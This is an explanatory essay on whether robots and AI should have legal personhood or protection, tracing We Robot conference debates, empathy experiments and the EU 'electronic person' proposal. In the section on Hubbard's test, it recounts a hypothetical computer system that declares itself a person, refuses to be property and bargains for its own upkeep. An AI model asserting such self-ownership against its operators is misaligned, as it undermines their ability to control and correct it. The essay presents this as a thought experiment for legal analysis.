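# Legal personhood and rights for robots and AI in the We Robot debates

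## What legal personhood means, and the 2012 dispute over robots as tools

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Human beings have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts, sue, and be held liable for their debts. Since 2012, lawyers, engineers and philosophers have argued at We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy, over whether robots or AI systems should have it too, or at least some of the rights that usually come with it. The conference takes no position. Much of the disagreement there depends on what speakers mean by "rights" or "person".

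*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) divides legal persons into natural persons, who are persons simply because they are human, and juridical persons, which are non-human entities that the law gives certain rights and duties. A company is the typical juridical person. Most others are also groups of people acting under one name, such as religious bodies or governments, but juridical persons also include temples in India, a river in New Zealand, and the ecosystem of Ecuador.

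A legal person does not have to be conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) uses that fact against people who reject any legal status for AI because machines have no inner life. Trusts, companies and states have no inner life either. This reply answers one objection to making a machine a legal person, but it does not give a reason for doing so.

Chesterman divides the reasons for legal personhood into instrumental and inherent ones. A company is a legal person for instrumental reasons, since this lets a business outlive its founders and limits what investors can lose. An inherent reason appeals to moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, whatever the law says. Legal personhood and moral status often don't go together. Roman law treated slaves as property, though they mattered morally as much as their masters did, and a company that exists only to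 hold a building is a legal person with no moral status. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly distinguishes fictional personhood, which states may confer on almost anything, from non-fictional personhood, which is for beings with fundamental rights as full members of society. It cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding fictional personhood.

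A legal person can also have some rights or duties without having others. A company can own land but cannot vote or marry, and a small child can inherit a house but cannot sell it. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) calls legal personhood "elastic" even for human beings. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) describes Novelli's proposal for "legal actors", which would bear duties without having the rights of a full legal person. The "electronic person" status that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 consisted mostly of such a duty, to compensate for damage a robot causes. Machines can also take part in legal transactions without any legal status. Chesterman notes that trading software already concludes contracts, and frameworks such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States make those contracts valid without treating the software as a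 person.

### A smashed robot

A man owns a companion robot, a furry talking device built to keep him company, and one evening he takes a hammer to it.

If a robot is ordinary property, an owner who smashes it with a hammer has broken his own belongings, and nobody has a legal complaint. If a neighbour smashes it, the owner can sue for its value, because the law treats the loss as the owner's and not the robot's.

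Suppose a statute forbids cruelty to social robots (robots designed to interact socially with people), along the lines Kate Darling proposed at We Robot in 2012. A prosecutor could charge a cruel owner, much like a man who beats his own dog. The court might fine the owner or bar him from keeping another robot. The fine would go to the state, and the robot would still own nothing and be unable to claim anything. The legislature may have passed the statute entirely for people's sake, such as to protect children who might be watching, without assuming that robots have any moral status.

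If the robot is a legal person with a right not to be damaged, the claim belongs to the robot. Someone would have to bring it on the robot's behalf, as directors act for a company, and the damages would go into a fund in the robot's name, perhaps to pay for repairs. The man could be liable even if he had bought the robot, just as a shareholder who burns down the company's warehouse owes the company for it. But the result depends on which rights the legislature granted. A robot whose only legal attribute was a duty to pay for damage it did to others would be a legal person but would have no claim against the man with the hammer.

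### We Robot and its first paper

Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded We Robot to get lawyers and engineers thinking early about the conflicts robots would bring, according to *Catoptromancy*, a net.wars column by the journalist Wendy Grossman. The conference first met at the University of Miami School of Law on 21 and 22 April 2012 and has met almost every year since. Froomkin opened the first meeting by arguing that cyberlaw had begun too late and that lawyers might still get robots right from the start, as Grossman reported in the Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*.

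We Robot has an unusual format in which authors do not present their own papers. According to the law school's *Program* (2018) for the 2019 meeting, the organisers put the papers online a month ahead and ask everyone to read them. At the meeting, a discussant summarises and analyses each paper, the authors reply very briefly, and the discussion then opens to the audience. Most sessions in 2012 already began with the discussant, according to the school's *Video Archive of We Robot 2012* (2012), which holds video and audio of the talks. There are few written accounts of what people said in the room. For the dispute over tools, the main ones are Grossman's report and a blog post by the philosopher Samir Chopra.

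The first paper on the programme was "How Should the Law Think About Robots?" by Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, both then at Washington University in St. Louis. It appeared in the collection *Robot Law* in 2016. Richards and Smart define a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent". In a review for Jotwell, Burkert (2014) quotes their longer definition, which describes a robot as a constructed system that shows both physical and mental agency but is "not alive in the biological sense". Requiring physical agency separates robots from mere software. Grossman reports that Smart told the audience, "My iPad can't stab me in my bed." The definition also attributes a kind of mental agency to robots, but Richards and Smart warn lawmakers against making too much of it.

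The warning starts from lawyers' habit of comparing any new technology with something they already know. Burkert highlights the paper's example of wiretapping. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line outside a house was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because no officer had gone inside. The constitutional privacy of phone calls depended on this view of a search as a physical intrusion until the Court abandoned it in 1967. Smart and Richards (2015) took the same message to engineers in *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, arguing that because lawyers will usually write the rules for robots, the way engineers describe their machines to lawmakers will shape those rules.

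Richards and Smart most want the law to avoid the metaphor of the robot as a synthetic human being, which they call the android fallacy. It draws on anthropomorphism, the human tendency to see feelings and intentions in things, which they often find among their own colleagues. In a passage that the technology site Slashdot reproduced in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, they complain that researchers call cameras "eyes" and say that robots are "scared" of obstacles. The same passage explains why the illusion is so persuasive. A robot's output follows strictly from its input, but a robot never receives exactly the same input twice, because its sensors register differences that people miss. Grossman's report gives half a degree of temperature or a slight change in the lighting as examples. An onlooker sees the robot act differently in what seems to be the same situation and concludes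 that it chose to do so.

Sousa e Silva (2016), in a review of *Robot Law*, retells the paper's example of the harm the android fallacy could do. Two driverless cars do the same job, but one has its driving system built invisibly into the vehicle and the other has a humanoid robot at the wheel. A court that had fallen for the fallacy might hold the manufacturer of the second car to a looser standard, as though the robot were a chauffeur who could share the blame. Burkert read the paper the same way, as an argument that the more human a robot seems, the more responsibility shifts away from its designers.

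The chauffeur is hypothetical, though, and Burkert, who admired the paper, observed that it discusses legal consequences only in general terms and does not list the possible legal problems. In 2012 the android fallacy was a prediction about a mistake lawmakers might make, but later writers have found traces of it among researchers. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) finds some in Shim and Arkin's classification of robot deception, which allows for a robot that lies for its own benefit, although self-interest requires a sense of self that robots do not have.

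### Tools for now, or tools for good

In person, Smart went further than the paper. Grossman quotes him as saying of robots, including sophisticated and autonomous ones, "They're always going to be tools." He was wary of thinking of a robot as anything other than "a really, really fancy hammer".

Chopra was a discussant at the conference and posted his reaction from the law school the same day. In Chopra (2012), *We Robot 2012*, he lists the suggestion that robots are "just tools" among the morning's common threads, without naming anyone, and says he still finds it "bizarre". He also doesn't find warnings about the android fallacy very useful. He writes that contemporary robots are not sophisticated enough to be people, but that "there is no impossibility proof" against their becoming sophisticated enough in the future.

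Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear which period each claim covers. According to the passage on Slashdot, robots are tools and will remain so "for many years". That and Chopra's statement that the robots of 2012 were not people can both be true. Only Smart's "always" contradicts Chopra, and Grossman's report gives no argument for it. The point about inputs and outputs, which shows that a robot's surprising behaviour has a mechanical cause, would not justify it either. That is a good reason not to read free will into the behaviour, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is uncaused, and companies became legal persons without anyone testing them for free will.

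Chopra's complaint that the warning is not useful seems weaker. The chauffeur example concerns who pays for a crash under present law, and it would still apply even if a robot a century from now deserved legal personhood.

The sources' different dates do not account for all of their disagreement. Richards and Smart write as if the danger were that people will mistake robots for humans. *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, a later post by Chopra, quotes his own book as saying that the law might come to treat artificial agents as legal persons "for reasons of expedience", with full moral personhood waiting until they have more sophisticated capacities. He lists practical considerations, such as whether an agent can control money, what the change would cost, and whether some simpler legal explanation would do. A legislature might run the system through a register. This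 argument does not commit the android fallacy, because it does not rely on a likeness between the machine and a human being, any more than an argument for making a river a legal person would. So even if Smart is right that robots will always be tools, it does not follow that they cannot be legal persons, only that the reason for making them so would have to be instrumental.

Chesterman, writing fourteen years later, accepts both points. He repeats the warning about the android fallacy, and he holds that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Calo, one of the conference's founders, was less willing to classify robots as tools. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he wrote that they "increasingly blur the line between person and instrument".

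### Hubbard's test for a machine that asks to be a person

If robots might one day be persons, courts would need a way to recognise one. During the discussions, Chopra suggested a benchmark borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which a robot would meet when people trusted it over its designers to report on its inner states. F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, had already published a much fuller test in the *Temple Law Review*.

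Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, begins with a message that appears one morning on every screen at a university. The computer system announces that it is now a person and refuses to be property. It offers 70 per cent of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Hubbard separates two claims in the message, that the machine has the capacities of a person and that it is therefore entitled to own itself. To establish the capacities, an entity must show by its behaviour that it has:

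1. complex thought and communication, along with some means of sensing and responding to the world around it;
2. an awareness of itself as an individual, and a plan for its own life that it cares about carrying out;
3. the capacity to share a community with other persons, if only because each side gains from doing so.

The second condition is harder to meet. Hubbard points out that a thermostat has a goal but does not care whether the room gets warm. A machine person would have to care about its own survival and about some purpose beyond it. He does not set a high standard for that purpose. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose chief pleasure is counting blades of grass, and Hubbard thinks a machine with that taste would qualify.

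An entity that passes the test gets a prima facie right to self-ownership, meaning the law should treat it as a person unless there is a very good independent reason to refuse. One such reason Hubbard takes seriously is the risk that superior machines would displace humans as the dominant species. He confines his argument to the legal right of self-ownership. He says moral personhood raises different and in some ways stricter questions, and he leaves aside whether a self-owning machine should also have the right to vote.

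Hubbard's test is in tension with the android fallacy. He deliberately judges machines by their behaviour to avoid having to say what consciousness is, while Richards and Smart warn that behaviour misleads people. Hubbard recognises the danger, noting that existing machines process data fast enough to give the appearance of emotion, but he does not detail how anyone would administer the test. That omission matters more now than it did in 2011. Language models simulate empathy with "disarming fluency", in Chesterman's words, and could produce the university computer's message on request. Fluent communication is therefore weaker evidence than it once was, and the test depends more on whether the machine cares about anything, which is the hardest of Hubbard's requirements to check from outside.

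The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012) programme lists Hubbard's paper as a study of liability for physical injuries from "sophisticated robots", with Chopra as its discussant. In the published version, as Sousa e Silva summarises it, Hubbard finds the existing American liability system fair and efficient and argues against fundamental change, though he expects manufacturers to bear more of the liability as people do less of the driving. Chopra questioned him about the claim that robots with "emergent" behaviour would lead to changes in the law of injuries. He asked how a court should recognise emergence, and how it should define autonomy, given that Kant's definition would exclude some human beings. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, later named the same difficulty first among the problems that robots present for law: their behaviour may be unpredictable,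 and someone must still divide the rights and responsibilities among the people involved. The liability chapters of *Robot Law*, including Hubbard's, deal only with human responsibility.

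## Kate Darling's proposal to protect social robots

At We Robot 2012, Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab asked whether the law should protect some robots because of what people feel for them. She accepted that the robots of the time were nowhere near as complex as animals. She had in mind a limited law against mistreating social robots, modelled on animal abuse laws.

The conference programme lists the paper as "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots". By September, Darling had changed "Rights" to "Protection". Darling (2012) used the new title, *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, when presenting the argument to engineers on a blog of the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the paper kept it in the 2016 book *Robot Law*. The law blog barnoldlaw (2012), in *Silicon Rights*, reprinted long extracts from the earlier version, which used the term "second-order rights". "Protection" is the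 clearer word because, like the cruelty statute in the example of the smashed robot, such a law would restrict what people may do without making the robot a legal person.

### From attachment to law

Darling starts from the difference between a social robot and a toaster. Neither has feelings, but a social robot is a physical object that behaves with some autonomy and is designed to interact socially with people. People anthropomorphise it even when they know how it works. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, reported taking it out of the room while they changed their clothes. Students at MIT put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot that simulates emotions with its face, because its expressions distracted them. People also anthropomorphise robots that weren't designed to be social. When the US military tested a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing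 a leg each time, the colonel in charge called off the test as "inhumane".

Darling argues that animal law reflects how people feel about animals more than what animals can feel. Many Americans eat beef but oppose slaughtering horses for meat, though no biological difference between cows and horses justifies the distinction. Campaigns to save the whales attracted little support until the public heard recordings of whale song. If legislatures protect the animals that people relate to, people may one day demand the same protection for robots.

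In the extracts on barnoldlaw, Darling considers whether a legislature should give in to the demand to protect robots. If law is a social contract that records what most people want, a widespread wish to protect robots is reason enough to do so. If law should instead serve the greater good, the legislature has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. Even then, if it ignores strong public feeling, people may disobey the law or take justice into their own hands.

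Darling draws on Immanuel Kant to answer the likely objection that animals can suffer and robots can't. Kant held that cruelty to animals is wrong because of what it does to the cruel person. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) quotes his example of a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living. Kant says the man breaches no duty to the dog, but damages the kindness in himself that he owes to other people. Darling extends this to robots. A parent who sees a toddler kick a robotic pet will step in partly because the toy was expensive and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. A law could set the same standard for everyone, and it might spare children the sight of someone "torturing" a robot like the one they love at home.

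The appeal to public feeling can justify a law only if many people want one. The Kantian argument could justify a law that nobody had asked for, but only if mistreating robots makes people worse.

### The dinosaur workshop and the mallet experiment

Darling's best-known evidence comes from a workshop she ran with Hannes Gassert at the Lift conference in Geneva in February 2013. She describes it in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (Darling, 2021), an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*. About 30 people, roughly 25 to 40 years old, split into five groups, and each group got a Pleo, a toy dinosaur that responds to touch and whimpers when held up by the tail. (Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, a report of a talk she gave later that year, says there were six.) The groups named their robots, dressed them up and entered them in a fashion show.

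After a coffee break, the organisers announced that the robots had tried to escape, told the participants to punish them, and then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Darling had expected some people to say that it was just a robot, but everyone refused. One person removed a Pleo's batteries to "spare it the pain". The organisers offered to let anyone save their own group's robot by hammering another group's. A woman tried, but stopped mid-swing and petted the dinosaur instead. A man took the hatchet to one robot only after the organisers threatened to destroy them all.

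Darling says the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, the participants could all see one another, and the organisers had spent 45 minutes encouraging them to bond with the toys. The discussion afterwards may be more revealing than the refusals. Most participants said it would be ridiculous for the law to protect robots from abuse. Darling compares them with people early in the animal rights movement who disliked cruelty to animals but thought laws against it went too far. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows that people can feel strongly about a robot without wanting a law to protect it.

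Darling, Nandy and Breazeal later ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015), with 101 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect, and was then handed a mallet and told to strike the toy. The toy moved around for some participants and stayed still for others. Some read no story about it, while others read that it was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and liked the colour red. A third group read a story that gave the toy a history but no name, saying that "this object" had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building, and had behaved oddly ever since. Each of the six resulting conditions had 16 to 18 people. The researchers measured how long people hesitated before striking, and counted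 a refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation.

On average, people hesitated for 5.44 seconds before hitting Frank and 6.06 seconds before hitting the nameless robot with a history, compared with 3.53 seconds when there was no story. Movement made no significant difference overall. The stories had most of their effect when the robot was still:

| | No story | Either story |
|---|---|---|
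| Still robot | 2.58 seconds | 6.45 seconds |
| Moving robot | 4.44 seconds | 5.05 seconds |

Darling and colleagues could not fully explain this pattern. They suggest that some people disliked the insect-like movement, or that the toy's simple scuttling disappointed people who had just read about its personality.

People might also hesitate because they don't want to break something valuable. To check, the researchers gave participants a standard empathy questionnaire. Those who scored high on "empathic concern", a tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.39 seconds, while those who scored low waited 3.55, which suggests that compassion was at least part of the reason. The evidence that stories matter is weaker. Each story's overall effect only just reached statistical significance, on a one-tailed test, though the difference was much clearer for still robots. Naming the robot Frank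 also had no detectable effect beyond that of a history without a name.

Darling (2015) draws practical conclusions from the experiment in *'Who's Johnny?'*. The paper was the first at We Robot 2015, with the roboticist Ken Goldberg as discussant, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015). Darling argues that because people respond to how others describe a robot, names and stories can encourage attachment where it helps and discourage it where it causes trouble, such as when a soldier takes risks to protect a bomb-disposal robot. Designers and employers can therefore use names and stories to influence how people treat robots without any new law.

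Neither study shows whether hurting robots makes people more violent. The workshop ended with a discussion and the experiment with a questionnaire, and nobody measured how participants later treated people or animals. The results show that many people hesitate to harm a lifelike machine, which could be true even if harming one had no lasting effect on anybody.

### Newer experiments on mistreating robots

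In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed each of 201 people one of three online videos. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people laughed at, kicked and pushed a simple two-legged robot or a humanoid. The spider-like robot was damaged most, but its viewers reported the least anger, and some were merely curious about why anyone would break its legs or whether it was a test. The other two videos provoked about equal anger. Since the videos differed in what people did as well as in the robot's shape, the laughter and kicking may account for some of the difference in anger.

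In the same study, most people who had watched the spider said that society should not protect robots by law. "It's called 'property law'," one wrote of the protection robots already have. Among participants with more traditional moral views who had watched one of the other two robots, about 40 per cent supported some kind of protection. Participants with more progressive views often made their support conditional, for instance on robots becoming sentient. This is more demand for protection than Darling found in Geneva, but making protection depend on sentience conflicts with her argument that a robot's own capacities need not matter. Several viewers also reasoned as Kant did, and one asked whether someone who bullies a machine would bully a child. Their answers show that people find the Kantian argument persuasive, but they are not evidence that it is true.

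Brain studies have looked for empathy more directly. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) describes earlier scans in which watching people abuse a robot produced brain activity similar to, but weaker than, that from watching violence against a human. *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* reports no significant difference in prefrontal activity between human and robot faces. It also found no significant difference between painful and neutral touch, so it may not have detected a response to pain at all and doesn't establish equal empathy for humans and robots.

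Work on "spillover" comes closer to the Kantian question, because it measures how people treat other people after dealing with a machine. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which an algorithm treated participants unfairly in a game about dividing money. Those participants were then less willing to punish an unfair human. There the machine mistreated the person, whereas Darling worries about people mistreating machines. The paper's own experiments test whether a cooperative or uncooperative encounter with a bot affects how someone treats a new human partner. This is the right kind of measure, but refusing to cooperate with a bot is much milder than attacking a robot dinosaur with a hatchet.

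### Objections and replies

A cruelty law would have to define which robots it covers. Darling's definition leaves out the landmine robot, since nobody designed it to be social, and a broader definition might cover far too much. YouTube had a similar problem in 2019, when it mistook videos of fighting robots for animal cruelty and removed them. Darling replies that animal abuse law also has to make difficult distinctions, though she admits that fast-changing technology makes the task harder.

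At Darling's 2013 talk, Andy Sellars of the Digital Media Law Project objected that she could have run the Pleo workshop with stuffed animals. Darling answered that, according to the psychologist Sherry Turkle, children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots. A small test for the radio show Radiolab also suggests that children treat robots differently from dolls. Six children held a Barbie doll upside down for about five minutes, until their arms got tired, but put down a Furby, a furry robot that said "Me scared!", after about a minute and a live hamster after eight seconds.

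Owners would also lose some control over their property. Darling points out that cruelty laws already limit what farmers may do to their own chickens, but concedes that a robot law would cost money to enforce and might discourage investment in robotics. The comparison with chickens helps her less here than elsewhere, because cruelty laws restrict farmers partly for the chickens' sake, while a robot law would restrict owners only for the sake of other people. The benefit to those people would therefore have to be substantial.

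Companies could exploit the attachment that the law was meant to protect. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics*, which experts drew up at a British research councils' retreat in 2010, warned that a manufacturer might claim a robot toy had "needs" in order to charge its owner more. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, an interview with Darling, Selinger (2021) raised a similar example from the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog, in which a robot vacuum cleaner coughs and tells "Daddy" that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Darling called the problem urgent and said that consumer protection law should deal with it. Hartzog had already argued at We Robot 2015 that the US Federal Trade Commission was the right agency for the job. Consumer law is a better remedy than a cruelty law, which might make the vacuum's threat more effective if letting a robot "die" counted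 as mistreatment. Darling's 2012 paper recognised part of this danger, noting that legal protection could raise the market value of social robots and speed up their sale.

The lack of causal evidence is the most serious problem for the Kantian argument. Many US states require professionals who find animal abuse to report it, and a report can lead to a child abuse investigation because the two kinds of abuse often occur together. But Darling acknowledges that this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other, since a cruel person may be cruel to everyone. Research on whether children who abuse animals become more violent is mixed. Selinger raised the comparison with violent video games, which most players seem to keep separate from real life. A robot shares a room with its owner, so the comparison may not hold, but nobody can assume that it fails.

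Darling has come to treat the Kantian claim as an open question. In 2013, when a woman said she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person, Darling said yes. In *The New Breed*, she writes that she wants evidence, not just intuition, to guide the rules. She doubts that research will ever settle the matter, and still predicts that the law will follow people's feelings whatever the evidence, as it did with animals. She told Selinger that nineteenth-century campaigners had no evidence that cruelty to animals led to cruelty to people, but the claim caught on anyway, helped by prejudice against the lower classes. When Selinger asked whether equally arbitrary reactions to cute robots would decide which ones got protection, she agreed, but added, "I'm not saying it's the best path."

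Darling still defends empathy for robots against critics who say that it uses up concern people owe one another. She cites a 2019 study by Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino in which Americans who supported animal rights were also more likely to support help for the poor and for minorities. This is some evidence that empathy is not in fixed supply, though the study concerned attitudes to animals, not machines.

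### Mulligan's case for revenge

People who can feel sorry for a robot can also be furious with one. Christina Mulligan of Brooklyn Law School builds on this in "Revenge Against Robots", arguing that the law might let people retaliate against a robot that has harmed them. Darling was the discussant for the paper at We Robot in April 2018, according to Stanford Law School's *We Robot 2018* (2018).

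Mulligan begins with an example in which a careless driver injures a pedestrian. A charity immediately pays all the pedestrian's costs, and the driver never thinks about the accident again. The pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel wronged. Mulligan calls what is missing "satisfaction", meaning the restoration of the victim's standing relative to the wrongdoer. Revenge can provide it, but so can an apology or a court's judgment, which is why some people sue for a symbolic dollar.

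When a robot causes the harm, a payment from its manufacturer may leave the victim just as dissatisfied. Mulligan imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and its programmers can't explain it. The law can still make the company pay, but Mulligan argues that it is most natural to say the robot itself caused the damage. On this view, the victim's anger at the robot is no more mistaken than anger at a dog that bites the postman.

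Mulligan answers the objection that a robot can't deserve punishment by arguing that philosophers have not settled what free will is or whether human beings have it. Either the robot is as blameworthy as a person, or it is like a rock and deserves nothing in particular, and in neither case does its moral status give anyone a reason to spare it. This removes an objection to revenge, but the case for revenge still depends entirely on what it does for the victim.

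Mulligan suggests that a court could order the owner of a robot that has harmed someone to give it up, as authorities sometimes destroy dangerous dogs over their owners' objections. If that would be too hard on an innocent owner, the owner could instead pay the robot's value, or the robot's memory could be erased so that it had to relearn its job. The most satisfying option for the victim might be "noxal surrender", an early medieval practice in which the victim or the victim's family received the animal or object that had caused serious harm. They could then keep the robot or beat it with a baseball bat. None of this would make the robot a legal person. Mulligan assumes that present and near-future robots are too simple for that question to arise.

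Mulligan's proposal applies Darling's reasoning to a different emotion. Both judge the treatment of a robot by its effect on people, and a legislature could adopt both ideas, much as the law forbids cruelty to dogs but lets officials destroy dangerous ones. According to Zuckerman, Darling suggested in 2013 that society might accept destroying a robot that people thought had wronged them. Darling and Mulligan disagree more about responsibility. In her interview with Selinger, Darling said that blaming a runaway robot is as absurd as blaming a tiger that a zookeeper negligently let out of its cage, but Mulligan thinks that anger at the animal can be perfectly rational, whoever pays for the damage.

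Mulligan's proposal also lacks, as yet, the psychological evidence it needs. Research she cites found revenge satisfying when the wrongdoer understood why it was suffering, which a robot may be unable to do in any way people would recognise. In place of that understanding, she proposes a formal procedure in which an official or the public acknowledges the wrong. Other research in her footnotes found that revenge can keep people dwelling on an injury they might otherwise have forgotten. Her examples of anger at machines are a man who shot down a drone over his house and a film scene in which office workers smash a printer, and neither shows that victims feel better for long. Smashing a robot in public could also expose children to the kind of scene Darling wants to keep from them. Mulligan thinks a formal, socially approved act of revenge might affect people differently from casual cruelty,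 but neither the Pleo workshop nor the mallet experiment tested this, because the robots in them had not harmed anyone.

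## The European Parliament's electronic person and what legislatures did next

Darling's proposed law against cruelty to robots and Mulligan's proposal to let people take revenge on them would both leave robots without legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of giving some robots a legal status with one duty, paying for the damage they cause.

Parliament adopted its non-binding resolution on robotics on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, could decline to follow it but had to give reasons, according to *Do robots have rights?*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

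The electronic person appears in paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). There, Parliament asks the Commission to study "all possible legal solutions" for deciding who pays when a robot causes damage. The options include compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for people who contribute to a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last option, which Parliament saw as a long-term one, is a new legal status for robots. Under it, the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

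Parliament's reason was that a robot that learns from experience may do things nobody foresaw. The existing rules cover damage that a victim can trace to a particular person, such as a manufacturer or owner who could have prevented it. Parliament thought that those rules would not identify who had to pay once robots made their own decisions. But Parliament also acknowledged in the resolution that the law can make manufacturers and owners strictly liable, in which case a victim has to prove only that the robot's malfunction caused the damage, not who was at fault. The gap was therefore smaller than Parliament suggested, since a legislature could close it by deciding in advance which human or company pays.

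### When the fund runs out

Take an invented example. A warehouse robot drives through a wall and does 500,000 euros of damage to the business next door. A fund set up for the robot holds 100,000 euros. Who pays the other 400,000 depends on who is liable:

| Who is liable | Fund pays | Others pay | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or maker | €100,000 | €400,000 (owner or maker) | €0 |
| Electronic person, no guarantor | €100,000 | €0 | €400,000 |
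| Electronic person with a guarantor | €100,000 | €400,000 (guarantor) | €0 |

In the second case, the neighbour can win a judgment for the full 500,000 euros but collect only a fifth of it. A guarantor solves that problem, but then the neighbour is no better off than under ordinary owner or maker liability. The status only spares the neighbour from working out whom to sue, and a register naming a liable owner would do the same. The table's figures also depend on the owner, maker or guarantor having the money. If they don't, the neighbour needs insurance to cover the loss, whatever the robot's legal status.

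Parliament anticipated part of this problem. In paragraph 52, it opposes limiting damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except for damage to property, which is what the neighbour suffered. Even for personal injury, an unlimited right to damages does not add money to the fund. Limiting contributors' liability, an option in paragraph 59(c), could leave the neighbour just as badly off even if the robot were not made a person.

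### The open letter and Delvaux's reply

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised an open letter asking the Commission to reject the idea. In an appeal for signatures, Nevejans described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April 2018 and gives 156 signatories. By 8 June it had 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post by a legal scholar who signed the letter.

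The signatories' technical objection was that Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots and misunderstood what "unpredictable" and "self-learning" mean. In passages that Gizmodo Australia quotes, they blame science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements". Their ethical concern was that lawmakers should weigh the effects of robots on society without haste and for the benefit of humanity. They considered legal personality for robots inappropriate whichever existing model the law followed, and rejected three. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprints the whole argument in translation:

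- If a robot had the status of a natural person, it would have human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of human beings.
- A company has people behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- A trust is complicated, would not settle who is liable, and still needs a human trustee.

The argument about natural persons is the weakest. Paragraph 59(f) mentions a duty to pay for damage, and a legislature can impose a duty without granting a right to dignity or citizenship. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo Australia that the signatories' reasoning was circular, and objected that they had ruled out rights even for future robots that might deserve them. The arguments about companies and trusts are stronger. Someone has to receive the lawsuit, manage the fund and decide whether to settle. A legislature could appoint a person to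 do this, but it could then make that person liable directly.

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had drafted Parliament's report, answered the experts on 13 April 2018. As Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences of a legal status. She accused the experts of reading only part of the report. She herself preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

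The resolution's text supports her. Paragraph 56 states that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". The annex, which sets out what Parliament wanted in the new law, calls for compulsory insurance and a back-up fund, but its liability recommendations do not include electronic persons. Nevejans was still right that the Commission might act on the idea, since Parliament had put it on an official list of options. But at a seminar in Utrecht that May, Sybe de Vries doubted that the EU's powers would easily allow it to create a whole new civil law regime for robots.

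Kate Darling, who had not signed the letter, also opposed electronic personhood. She told Gizmodo Australia that it would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She also said that unpredictable behaviour was nothing new, since a cat makes its own decisions and nobody holds it legally responsible. Her opposition is consistent with her proposal to protect social robots, which would not make them responsible for anything.

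### Liability shields, agents and companies

In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the fullest case against the Parliament's idea. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person and choose which rights and duties to give it. But they objected that people would use the robot as a liability shield, which would keep those who profit from an activity from paying for the harm it causes. A business could give its riskiest work to a robot with little money and leave the victims to sue the robot.

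The main precedent Bryson and her co-authors cited involved the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the Council alone owed the debts. Courts can hold the people who control a legal person liable, but they rarely do. Bryson and her co-authors added that this remedy might not work for an autonomous robot, because there might be nobody instructing it. The robot itself might have no money, and imprisoning it would serve no purpose.

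Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, answers that this argument confuses two kinds of legal status. A legal agent can make deals or incur obligations that the law recognises. A full legal person also has rights of its own, such as constitutional rights. Enslaved people in ancient Rome could do business although they were not legal persons. They often traded with a *peculium*, money or property that the head of the household had set aside for them. Conversely, small children have legal rights although they are not held liable for business debts. Pagallo therefore thinks that the risk of a liability shield should inform how we design rules for robots as agents, but does not settle whether robots should be persons. He recommends testing registers, insurance and a modern *peculium*, perhaps in special zones like those in Japan. He rejects full personhood for the foreseeable future because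 current robots are not conscious and cannot suffer.

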